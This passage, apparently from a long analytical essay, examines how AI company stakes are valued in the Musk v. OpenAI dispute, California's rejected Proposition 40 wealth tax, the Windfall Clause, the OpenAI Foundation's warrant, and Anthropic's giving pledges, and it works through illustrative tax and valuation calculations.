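*Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), filed by OpenAI, attacks every step of Wazzan's calculation. It argues that he looked at Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, xAI, and that nobody could repeat the calculation because he had no formula for combining the factors. When a lawyer asked how much of the range came from donations and how much from other help, he answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it."

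The objections to Musk's claim are strong. The low end of what he seeks from OpenAI alone is more than 1,700 times what he gave. Musk donated his $38 million, but even OpenAI's first outside investors, who had bought a financial stake, accepted a limit of 100 times their money. That limit would have been $3.8 billion on $38 million.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was also doubtful. At a hearing in March 2026 she suggested that the figure rested on "numbers out of the air", Capacity (2026) reports. She let Wazzan testify anyway, because the legal test was whether his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, and start-up valuation has few settled methods. She also kept the attorneys general's decisions from the jury, since nobody from either office would testify and face questions about them.

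Wazzan treated the whole of the OpenAI gain as the charity's, so the charity itself would have paid if Musk had won, and could have lost half or more of its new stake to him. Three weeks before the trial, in his *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk instead asked the court to return the gains, including Microsoft's, to the charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the October 2025 exchange. OpenAI objected that this was a different case, and that Musk's own nonprofit-law expert, David Schizer, did not object to the exchange. Schizer had testified beforehand that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but the earlier restructurings.

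If Schizer is right, the charity lost most of its value in 2019 and 2023, when it agreed to the caps and the order of payments, and the 2025 exchange only converted what was left. Mowshowitz and The Midas Project hold nearly the reverse view, that the capped structure was a good deal for the public and giving it up was the mistake. Both could be partly right, but adding the two losses together would be inconsistent, because the more generous the caps were to investors, the less the charity could lose by removing them.

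Local News Matters reports that at the trial, which began in late April, Schizer's task was to judge hypothetical facts that Musk's lawyers hoped to prove. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake was worth almost $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation, and nearly a quarter of what the charity had received in October. Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman had not given most of it to the charity.

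On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already warned that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known about his claims is a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if the appeal succeeded, the revived case would be about promises to a donor, not the price the charity accepted.

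The attorneys general are better placed to reopen that question. California's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, and Bonta reserved all his rights. To use those rights, he would probably need evidence that OpenAI's account of the exchange was wrong, and the valuations that could provide that evidence are still private.

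## Can a wealth tax be charged on a founder's unlisted shares?

To charge a wealth tax, a government needs a price for a founder's shares on a fixed date, whether or not anyone is selling. Income tax in the United States avoids this problem because a founder whose shares rise from nothing to $18 billion owes tax on the gain only after selling.

In November 2026, California voters rejected a wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Proposition 40, a ballot measure from a health-care workers' union, would have charged people worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. It would have applied to those who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, based on what they owned on 31 December. Wealthy opponents put $378.4 million into defeating it and backing rival measures, more than ten times what its supporters raised, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters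 more than 10 to one*.

Most of the wealth involved was easy to price. The tax's drafters, three law professors and the economist Emmanuel Saez, cite a Forbes estimate that 72% of California billionaires' wealth is in listed shares (Galle, Gamage and colleagues, 2026, *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*). The tax on the other 28%, about $610 billion, would have been about $30 billion. That 28% is harder to price, and it includes founders' shares in unlisted AI companies.

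### The rules for unlisted companies

The measure's official proponent, Jimenez (2025), filed its text as *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*. It gave unlisted companies a default value:

value of the company = book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit over three years

Book value is what the company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts. The formula would value a company with a book value of $50 billion and average profits of $10 billion at $125 billion. If the average was a loss, the formula treated it as zero, so the company was valued at its book value.

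This formula suits an established business much better than an AI company, whose price depends on profits it has yet to make. Anthropic's convertible notes became a larger debt as its share price rose, which lowered its book value. The formula would therefore have given Anthropic a lower value as investors valued it more highly.

Galle and colleagues accept that the formula works badly for a successful start-up without profits. The Act therefore added a floor, so that a company could not be valued at less than it was in any funding round or other sale of its shares within two years.

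Under a second rule, the Act presumed that anyone with a voting interest in an unlisted company owned at least as large a percentage of the company as they held of its votes. A third rule banned any discount that would value part of a company at less than its proportional share of the whole company's value.

The founder could challenge the formula, the floor or the voting rule, but only with "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than "more likely than not". The state's tax authority, the Franchise Tax Board, could also challenge the formula or the voting rule if the result was too low.

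### One founder, four tax bills

Suppose a founder has 2% of the shares and 10% of the votes in an unlisted company that has never made a profit. Its book value is $100 billion, and investors in its last funding round valued it at $900 billion.

| Value of the company | Founder's percentage | Taxable stake | Tax at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (formula) | 2% (shares) | $2 billion | $0.1 billion |
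| $100 billion (formula) | 10% (votes) | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $900 billion (last round) | 2% (shares) | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $900 billion (last round) | 10% (votes) | $90 billion | $4.5 billion |

A literal reading of the Act gave the result in the last row. The floor replaced the formula's value and the voting rule replaced the founder's 2% stake, so the tax came to a quarter of what the shares were worth at the last price. Selling shares to pay it would also have triggered federal and state tax of about 37% on the gain, so the founder would have had to sell roughly $7.2 billion of shares, or 40% of the stake.

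The founder could probably have avoided the voting rule, because a share register and a company charter are very clear evidence. If both show that the founder receives 2% of any dividend and 2% of the price in a sale, the 10% figure is clearly wrong. The bill would then be $0.9 billion, which depends on the $900 billion valuation.

That figure is hard to use because the Act never defined "valuation". Headline valuations for funding rounds are fully diluted, while a founder's 2% may be a share of existing stock only. At Anthropic's November ratio of existing to fully diluted shares, 2% of the existing shares is about 1.45% of the fully diluted total. The founder's stake would then be worth $13 billion, and the tax would be about $0.65 billion.

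A founder's ordinary shares may also be worth less than the preferred shares that set the price. Adjusting for the 58% average overvaluation that Gornall and Strebulaev found would reduce $0.9 billion to about $0.57 billion. The ban on discounts might have blocked that correction, along with the usual discount for shares that are hard to sell.

The floor also gave small sales a large effect on the tax. The tax on Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth almost $30 billion in May, would have been about $1.5 billion. At November's $1.25 trillion valuation, the same stake would be worth about $44 billion and the tax would be $2.2 billion. A sale of less than 1% of the company would have added $0.7 billion to one person's bill. The Act also made no allowance for the higher prices that chip and cloud suppliers can afford to pay.

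Walczak objects in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent* that a company can lose much of its value within two years. He is a senior fellow at the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposed the measure. At the end of 2019, for example, a rule like this would have started from WeWork's January valuation of $47 billion. WeWork's founder could easily have shown the loss by citing SoftBank's rescue, which valued the company at about $8 billion. A founder whose company had lost value without a new sale would have had a much harder time, because the only evidence would have been brokers' quotes and an appraiser's opinion.

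### Do votes count as ownership?

The public argument was mostly about listed companies, whose founders often hold shares with extra votes. Walczak calculated what these founders would owe under the voting rule. Tony Xu, who founded the delivery company DoorDash, owns 2.6% of it but has 57.6% of the votes. He would owe $2.62 billion on shares worth $2.41 billion, or $4.17 billion including the tax on selling shares to pay it. Mark Zuckerberg, with 13.6% of Meta and 61% of its votes, would owe $48 billion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has no extra votes, would owe the ordinary 5%.

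Walczak concedes that Xu would almost certainly have won a challenge. He also calculates his figures by multiplying each founder's share of the votes by the company's market value. For unlisted shares, the Act started from book value and profits, which usually give a much lower figure for a fast-growing company. His totals are therefore right only if everyday trading on an exchange counts as a "sale of equity", which would set a minimum value for the shares.

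The drafters called this reading false. Galle and colleagues say the voting rule was aimed at family businesses that use trusts to shrink their taxable wealth, and that it did not apply to companies on the stock market. Sosa (2026) reports in *The architects of California's wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* that the law professors also wrote an open letter promising that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their shares. One of them, Brian Galle, said a judge would look to the proponents' public statements, so they would have the last word.

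The Act's text is less clear than either side suggests. It exempted "publicly traded assets" from the voting rule, not shares in publicly traded companies. Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, points out that founders' special shares do not trade, because they turn into ordinary shares when sold. But the Act let the Franchise Tax Board treat an asset as publicly traded if its value was easy to find. The valuation firm Stout thinks the case for treating the special shares this way is strong where they have the same economic rights as the listed shares and convert freely into them. Walczak accepts that the drafters did not intend the voting rule to apply to these shares, and the Board would very likely have agreed with them, though it declined to comment before the vote.

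The drafters' reply is much weaker for founders of unlisted companies. Galle and colleagues call the formula optional because a founder could submit an appraisal instead. But the Act required the founder to show first, by clear and convincing evidence, that the formula or the voting rule was substantially wrong, so the critics read it correctly on that point.

Anthropic would have been an unusual case under either reading. Its seven co-founders own roughly equal stakes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The special share that gives the seven 50.1% of ordinary votes carries no economic rights, and Anthropic issued it shortly before its listing. If Anthropic had stayed private and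 never issued that share, the voting rule would have added little or nothing to each founder's tax, which would have been about $1 billion based on the May round.

After the listing, three answers were possible at the offer price of $83:

- On the drafters' reading, a 2% stake was worth about $22 billion, and the tax was $1.1 billion.
- On the literal reading, the special share was an unlisted interest with 50.1% of the votes. It would count as half of a $1.1 trillion company and add about $28 billion of tax, or $4 billion per founder.
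- If the Board looked only at the company that holds the share, it would find an entity with almost no assets or profits, and the share would add nothing.

Even the 50.1% is disputable, because the Act counted "other direct control rights" as well as votes, and a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. An appraiser could easily have shown that a share with no right to any money is not worth half the company. But control of Anthropic is surely worth something to its founders, and a standard based on what a willing buyer would pay can't measure that value when there can be no buyer.

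The definition of "publicly traded" could also have covered unlisted companies. It included anything "available on an online or electronic platform that regularly matches buyers and sellers", which is roughly what Forge and Hiive do for private shares. On that reading, the founder in the example would be taxed on the brokers' price at the end of December. A premium like July's 24% on Anthropic would raise the founder's bill from $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion. The Board might well have refused to rely on such uncertain prices.

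### Challenging the price

A founder who thought $900 billion was too high would have needed a certified appraisal. Careful appraisers can disagree widely about a frontier AI company, and even PitchBook's central estimate for Anthropic ranged from $550 billion to $875 billion.

The Act penalised a founder whose valuation fell far below the Board's. Suppose the founder's appraiser valued the company at $550 billion, so the founder reported $11 billion of shares and paid $550 million. If the Board set the value at $900 billion, the founder would owe another $350 million. That is more than 40% of the tax reported, so the Act would have treated it as a "gross" understatement and added a penalty of 40% of the shortfall, or $140 million. The Board could also have charged the appraiser up to 4% of the shortfall, or $14 million.

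Stout warned that some national valuation firms were likely to refuse this work. It also found the Act's instructions contradictory, because appraisers had to find the price a willing buyer would pay but ignore the discounts willing buyers normally demand. Stout sells appraisals, so it had a commercial interest in these rules, but both problems are visible in the Act's text. Walczak expects that the penalties would have pushed appraisers towards high values, to please the Board and protect themselves. Without any penalty, founders would have had an incentive to hire whichever appraiser gave the lowest value.

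### Paying without selling

Mark Cuban, an entrepreneur and investor, argued that many founders are billionaires only on paper and could not pay the tax. The Act offered them two ways to spread out or delay payment.

Taxpayers could pay in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. That raised the total from 5% to 5.75% of their wealth on 31 December 2026. The amount owed stayed the same even if the company later collapsed.

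Founders with few listed assets could use a deferral account. They would pay nothing until they took money out of the company, then 5% of whatever they took. "If the business fails, they won’t have to pay anything," Saez told Fortune (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meet the venture capital and crypto billionaires quietly bankrolling the fight*). The table shows both choices for the founder with 2% of the shares, assuming the founder owns no listed assets and later sells the whole stake without dilution.

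| Value of the company at the sale | Founder receives | Tax paid by instalments | Tax paid through deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $0 | $1.04 billion | $0 |
| $300 billion | $6 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $900 billion | $18 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $54 billion | $1.04 billion | $2.7 billion |

Deferral removes most of the valuation problem because the sale sets the price. It would also have protected this founder from the $4.5 billion bill, since the tax would be 5% of the actual proceeds, regardless of votes. Walczak argues that the voting rule would still have set the amount owed, but on my reading of the text, that rule could have mattered again only if the founder closed the account while the company was still private.

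The account was open only to someone whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their listed assets, and only for the excess. A founder who owed $0.9 billion and held $1 billion of listed shares could not use it, even though selling those shares might leave only about $0.63 billion after tax. Anthropic's founders could not have used it either, because most of their wealth became listed six weeks before the valuation date. Anthropic's share price also moved so much that the tax depended heavily on the valuation date. The tax on a 2% stake would have been about $1 billion at the lowest price on 25 November and $1.6 billion at the close on 3 December.

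The drawback for the state is delay, because the union wanted money to replace federal health funding over the next five years, and a founder who keeps control of a company may not sell for decades. The account still applied to founders who left California, and it became due when a founder died.

### Taxing the sale, or taking shares

Some tax designs don't require valuing unlisted shares every year. Under the Billionaires Income Tax, a federal bill from Senator Ron Wyden, the owner of an unlisted business would pay tax on the gain when selling it, plus an interest-like charge for the delay. According to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, the gain would be spread evenly over the years of ownership, and the charge would be interest on the tax that each year's portion would have produced.

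Suppose a founder pays nothing for a stake and sells it ten years later for $18 billion. Spread evenly, the gain is $1.8 billion a year. At illustrative rates of 20% for tax and 5% for interest, the founder would owe $3.6 billion in tax and about $0.9 billion in interest. Spreading the gain evenly is simple but inaccurate for AI companies, which tend to gain value late. An early founder of Anthropic would pay interest on gains that had not yet happened.

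The other approach is to collect the tax in shares. If the founder with 2% handed over a twentieth of the stake, the state would own 0.1% of the company, whatever the company was worth. Nobody would need an appraisal, and the founder would not need cash. This is close in economic terms to the deferral account, which also gives the state 5% of whatever the shares eventually sell for, except that the state could choose when to sell. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who backed Proposition 40, suggested a halfway version in which founders hand shares to the state in exchange for a loan to pay the tax. That version still requires a valuation to calculate the tax.

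A tax collected in founders' shares would need a way around private companies' limits on transfers. Taxing the company avoids this problem because the company can issue new shares. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would tax companies in this way. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, with the shares going into a public fund.

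The size of the tax depends on its wording. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes it as 50% of the company's outstanding equity. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 500 new ones to the fund, the fund owns a third of the company. The company would have to issue 1,000 for the fund to own half. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes the aim as a 50% ownership stake, which would halve the founder's 2%. It also cites a legal precedent from 1929, when the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

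Supporters put the value of the fund's shares at about $7 trillion. Half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be worth only about $1.5 trillion at their latest prices, so most of the $7 trillion must come from much larger listed companies. The government can collect a tax in shares without valuing them, but planning how to spend the proceeds still requires a valuation.

### Switzerland and Norway

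Switzerland has taxed wealth every year for generations. Galle and colleagues say their formula has worked there for decades, but the usual Swiss method is a little different. It averages a company's earnings value and its net assets, giving the earnings value twice the weight. Swiss cantons commonly value a young company at its net assets alone until it has representative profits. Zurich moved to this approach in 2016, after founders complained about being taxed at the prices set in their funding rounds.

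Norway values unlisted companies at their net assets for tax purposes and leaves out goodwill a company has built up itself. A funding round therefore raises the taxable value by the cash it brings in, whatever the new share price. Norway taxes 80% of the value of a person's shares, at a top rate of 1.1% a year. If the invented company's net assets for tax were also $100 billion, its founder would owe about $18 million a year, compared with $158 million if Norway used the price from the last round.

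These rules spare founders from paying tax on money they may never receive, but they exclude most of an AI company's value from the tax. They also give founders a reason to keep the company private, because the taxable value jumps when it lists. The Norwegian founder's taxable stake would go from $2 billion to $18 billion even if the business had not changed. Proposition 40's floor would have greatly reduced that incentive.

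Galle and colleagues report that wealth taxes raise about 4% of all tax revenue in Switzerland and just over 1% in Norway. Both taxes also apply to people with far less wealth than billionaires. These people's homes and savings are easy to value, so the totals are weak evidence of how well either country taxes shares in a very valuable start-up.

### Proposition 42 and the federal bills

On the day Californians rejected the tax, they also voted on Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on owning or controlling personal property. The ban names business interests and covers assets held indirectly (GrowSF, *Annotated Legal Text*). The Associated Press called the measure as passing on 13 November, when it led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*). Billionaires were its main backers and spent $159 million on it (Yu,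 Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

The new rule blocks a repeat of Proposition 40 and most other taxes that depend on where someone lived before the tax took effect. Proposition 40's drafters had meant to use that kind of residency test to stop billionaires from leaving. The state can still tax income, including gains on shares when their owner sells, but it cannot tax unlisted shares every year, even if it could value them perfectly. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that supporters of Proposition 40 have threatened to return in 2028. They would now also have to persuade voters to change the new ban in the state constitution.

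Proposition 42 does not bind Congress, where several wealth tax bills are pending. In their summary of the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*, Warren, Jayapal and Boyle (2026) propose an annual tax of 2% on household wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion. The founder in the example would owe $529 million a year if the tax authority valued the shares at the last funding round's price, and $49 million if it used book value. Warren, Jayapal and Boyle promise new tools for valuing such assets but do not describe them in the summary.

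Sanders and Khanna's bill is steeper, taxing billionaires' wealth at 5% a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*. A founder who sold 5% of the remaining stake each year to pay it would go from owning 2% of the company to 1.2% in a decade, before any tax on the sales. An annual tax would correct some errors, since a valuation that proved too high would fall in later years. Proposition 40 would have taxed one day's price, with no refund if that day turned out to be the peak. A federal wealth tax, unlike a state one, also faces a constitutional dispute over whether Congress would have to divide the total among the states by population.

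## What is a promise to share AI profits worth?

A wealth tax requires a price on a fixed date, but a promise to share future profits can be paid when the money arrives. The promise's value depends largely on what triggers payment, which can be the company's profit, its share price, or a person's decision to sell shares and give the money away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Anthropic's founders have made promises of the last two kinds. No frontier AI company seems to have signed the best-known proposal for payments triggered by profit.

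### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The payment would work like an income tax, with profit brackets set as fractions of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

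| Company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in this bracket that it donates |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

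$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

That is a little under 10% of the profit. At today's gross world product of roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its profit passed $120 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion in October. A company worth $30 trillion, with an annual profit of $1.2 trillion, would owe $10.8 billion. US federal corporate tax, at 21%, could take up to $252 billion of the same profit.

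The clause would therefore cost investors very little. In the invented example with a 10% chance of a $30 trillion outcome, it would lower the price by less than 1%, while a cap of ten times the money invested lowered it by about two-thirds. O'Keefe and colleagues give a company a 1% chance of reaching their 2060 example and then owing the same sum every year. They put the expected cost today at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (The 10% discount rate they mention gives closer to $1 billion, so they presumably used a slightly higher rate.)

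A low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend in court, because US courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could have known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were reasonable pay when the company was small.

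The clause needs a definition of profit, though it doesn't need a valuation. Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was more than 100 times its operating loss, and a clause based on net profit could make a company like Alphabet donate out of unrealized gains. If Alphabet signed on behalf of Google DeepMind, somebody would also have to decide how much of Alphabet's advertising profit came from AI.

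Companies could also rearrange themselves to pay less. If the company in the 2060 example split in half, each half would earn $2.5 trillion and stay out of the 20% bracket. Together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A well-drafted contract could count both halves as one company, but O'Keefe and colleagues accept that drafting can't stop a firm determined to break its promise.

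They also concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. Their main reasons for a private promise are that it requires persuading a few companies, not a political majority, and that the money could go to people in any country, whereas national tax revenue is normally spent in the country that collects it.

### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

Besides its ordinary shares, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has a warrant that pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Counting from the October 2025 exchange, that period ends in October 2040. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires.

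The starting price valued the company at $500 billion. The pre-money valuation of $730 billion in early 2026 was about 1.5 times that, and the $1.25 trillion sought in the autumn would put the share price at about 2.1 times its starting level. (Both ratios ignore shares issued to staff in between.) A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. From 2.1 times, it requires about 12% a year, which is less than many investors in such a risky company would want. But if they are counting on a small chance of an enormous outcome, the average price in 2040 could be far above the tenfold threshold while the most likely price is below it.

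The threshold seems to ignore inflation, which makes it easier to reach. With 3% annual inflation, a tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years is only a 6.4-fold rise in real terms. New shares make the threshold harder to reach because they raise the valuation needed for a tenfold share price. The shares sold in March alone raised it to about $5.8 trillion. Large dividends would also hold the share price down, so unless the warrant's terms adjust for dividends, shareholders could do extremely well while the warrant pays nothing.

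A new tax filing lists $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant, which gives a clue to how many shares the warrant covers.

If the warrant is an ordinary option to buy at ten times the October 2025 price, the standard option formula gives a rough idea of its size. The formula needs an interest rate, here 4%, and a guess at how much the share price will fluctuate:

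| Assumed yearly fluctuation in the share price | Value of the right to buy one share | Share of OpenAI that $26.8 billion of rights would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about a fifth of a share | 23% |
| 60% | about half a share | 10% |

Suppose the right covers 10% of OpenAI and the Foundation takes its gain in shares. The Foundation gets nothing at nine times the starting price, shares equal to 1.7% of the company at twelve times, and 5% at twenty times. The actual terms may differ, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what assumptions the filing used.

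### What the Foundation owns and spends

The Foundation had 26% of OpenAI before the round that closed in March 2026. If nothing else changed, the new shares reduced its percentage but left the value of its stake alone:

26% × $730 billion ÷ $852 billion = 22.3%

22.3% × $852 billion = $190 billion

In February OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". The small gap probably reflects shares issued to staff since October, or cautious rounding. An anonymous web page, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), gives the Foundation 25.8%, worth $220 billion. The $220 billion appears to be the percentage from before the round multiplied by the valuation after it, which overstates the stake by about $30 billion. At the autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth a little under $280 billion.

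Very little of this has reached anyone yet. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience" (technical protection against harm from AI). He gave no deadline. The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that pace, approving $25 billion would take almost 17 years.

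The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the US rule that generally makes private foundations spend about 5% of their assets each year, which in its case would be over $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that it is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity. Its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, therefore decide how fast it spends. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

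The Foundation also has a practical excuse. Its wealth is in unlisted shares, and raising $25 billion would mean selling about 9% of its stake. OpenAI itself was struggling that autumn to sell $20 billion of new shares, so the Foundation would have been competing with it for the same buyers and would probably have had to accept a lower price. A listing in 2027 would make selling much easier.

### Anthropic's fund and its employees

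In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers made worse off by AI.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the first 5% is already in the fund, which holds 846.8 million shares. The additions are weaker than OpenAI's warrant, because the board can decline to make them. The first addition would cost other shareholders about $45 billion. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the IPO price of $83, which puts the first trigger at $124.50. The shares reached $124.17 on 4 December, 33 cents below that trigger.

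The fund's potential share depends heavily on how Anthropic counts the later steps. If each step is 50% above the last one, a tenfold rise in the price triggers five additions, and the fund could reach 15% of the company. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same rise triggers 18 additions, and the fund could reach 41%. Under the second reading, the fund would own the whole company at about 25 times the IPO price, so Anthropic almost certainly means the first or plans a limit.

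The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, a form it chose over a charity so that it could switch between types of giving. But while two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's Foundation, which has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, Anthropic's fund has no such supervisor. Anthropic has promised more detail about the fund's governance, and until then it is hard to tell how firmly the shares are committed.

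Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares, adding three for each share pledged by staff who have been there long enough and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of its staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. The match dilutes every shareholder by about 3%.

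### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its figure on the May funding round. At the IPO price the pledge was worth $112 billion. The whole increase came from the 41% rise in the price, since the founders had promised no more shares.

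Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Founders still own the shares they have pledged, so Proposition 40 would presumably have taxed those shares.

The founders have less reason than most donors to go back on the pledge. Giving away shares usually means giving away votes, but according to the prospectus, the founders would keep their voting majority through their special share. Delay would not necessarily shrink the gift, since the shares can earn a return in the meantime. The bigger danger is that a founder's plans change over several decades, or that heirs inherit shares that nobody was obliged to donate.

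The table prices all of Anthropic's promised shares at three prices from its first two weeks on the stock market.

| Promise | Who can stop it | At $73.85 (25 November low) | At $83 (IPO price) | At $121.04 (3 December close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, first 5% | Anthropic owns the fund, rules not yet published | $63 billion | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges | each employee, probably until the shares reach a charity | $18 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion |
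| Company match | depends on the employees' pledges | $41 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Founders' pledge | each founder | $99 billion | $112 billion | $163 billion |
| Total | | $221 billion | $248 billion | $362 billion |

According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. The shares in the table come to about 17% of the fully diluted count and 22% of the basic count, so the claim is fair. But the founders can cancel 45% of the total.

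Its spending so far is much smaller. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Together these amount to less than 0.2% of the total at the IPO price.

### Selling the shares

Holders can't sell most of these shares yet. Most agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, though the restriction could end earlier, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' restriction lasts up to 365 days, but some of their shares could be released at around 180 days. Employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring, so the value of their donations will depend on the share price then.

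The promised shares number about 3 billion, 2.7 times as many as Anthropic sold to the public in its listing. Selling 5 million a day to avoid pushing the price down would take 600 trading days, or more than two years. If the sellers sold faster and the average price fell 10% below $83, the charities would receive about $25 billion less.

The fall might be small, though. When a founder sells, investors usually worry that the founder knows something bad. A founder who announces a schedule of sales for charity gives them less reason to worry. Someone would still have to buy the shares, and employees and early investors will be selling at the same time.

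Donated money can also sit in an account before it reaches the charities that will spend it. Many donors give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The donor can't take the money back, but US law sets no date by which the fund must pass it on.

### Stakes for the public

Public ownership would not depend on a founder's goodwill. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his public fund on 1 June, the day Anthropic submitted its draft IPO filing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) included the proposal among the political questions facing the listing.

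The fund would pay nothing for its shares because it would receive them as a tax. Existing shareholders would bear the whole cost, and they could react before the bill passes. If investors saw a 5% chance of losing half of their stake, they would pay about 2.5% less for the shares today.

The OpenAI Foundation is one of those shareholders. If OpenAI doubled its share count to give the public fund half the company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to 11.1%, a loss of about $139 billion at the autumn valuation. Unless the bill exempted charities, part of the public's gain would come from an organisation that already has to use its money for the public.

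A government that buys shares needs a price, and the public gains immediately only if that price is below what the shares are worth. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, when the market price was $24.80. The discount, which anyone could calculate because Intel was publicly listed, gave the government an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion, although most of its payment was grant money it had already awarded to Intel.

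The government would have to choose which valuation of OpenAI to use. If it put in $50 billion of new money, it would get 5.5% of the company at the March valuation and 3.8% at the pre-money figure of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's listed shares have a clear price on any given day, but $50 billion would have bought 677 million of them at the low on 25 November and only 413 million at the close on 3 December. Norway's public wealth fund mostly avoids this problem by buying small stakes in thousands of listed companies over many years. A fund like that would own very little of each AI company, and nothing of OpenAI until it lists.

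A government could also ask for warrants in return for help such as loans or land. The US Treasury did this when it rescued banks in 2008, and it set the purchase price at the average market price over the previous 20 trading days. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so the government would probably have to use the price from a funding round. If it received the right to buy 5% of today's shares and OpenAI's existing shares were later worth $2 trillion, it would gain $57 billion at the March price but only $37.5 billion at the autumn price.

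## Does a high valuation show market power?

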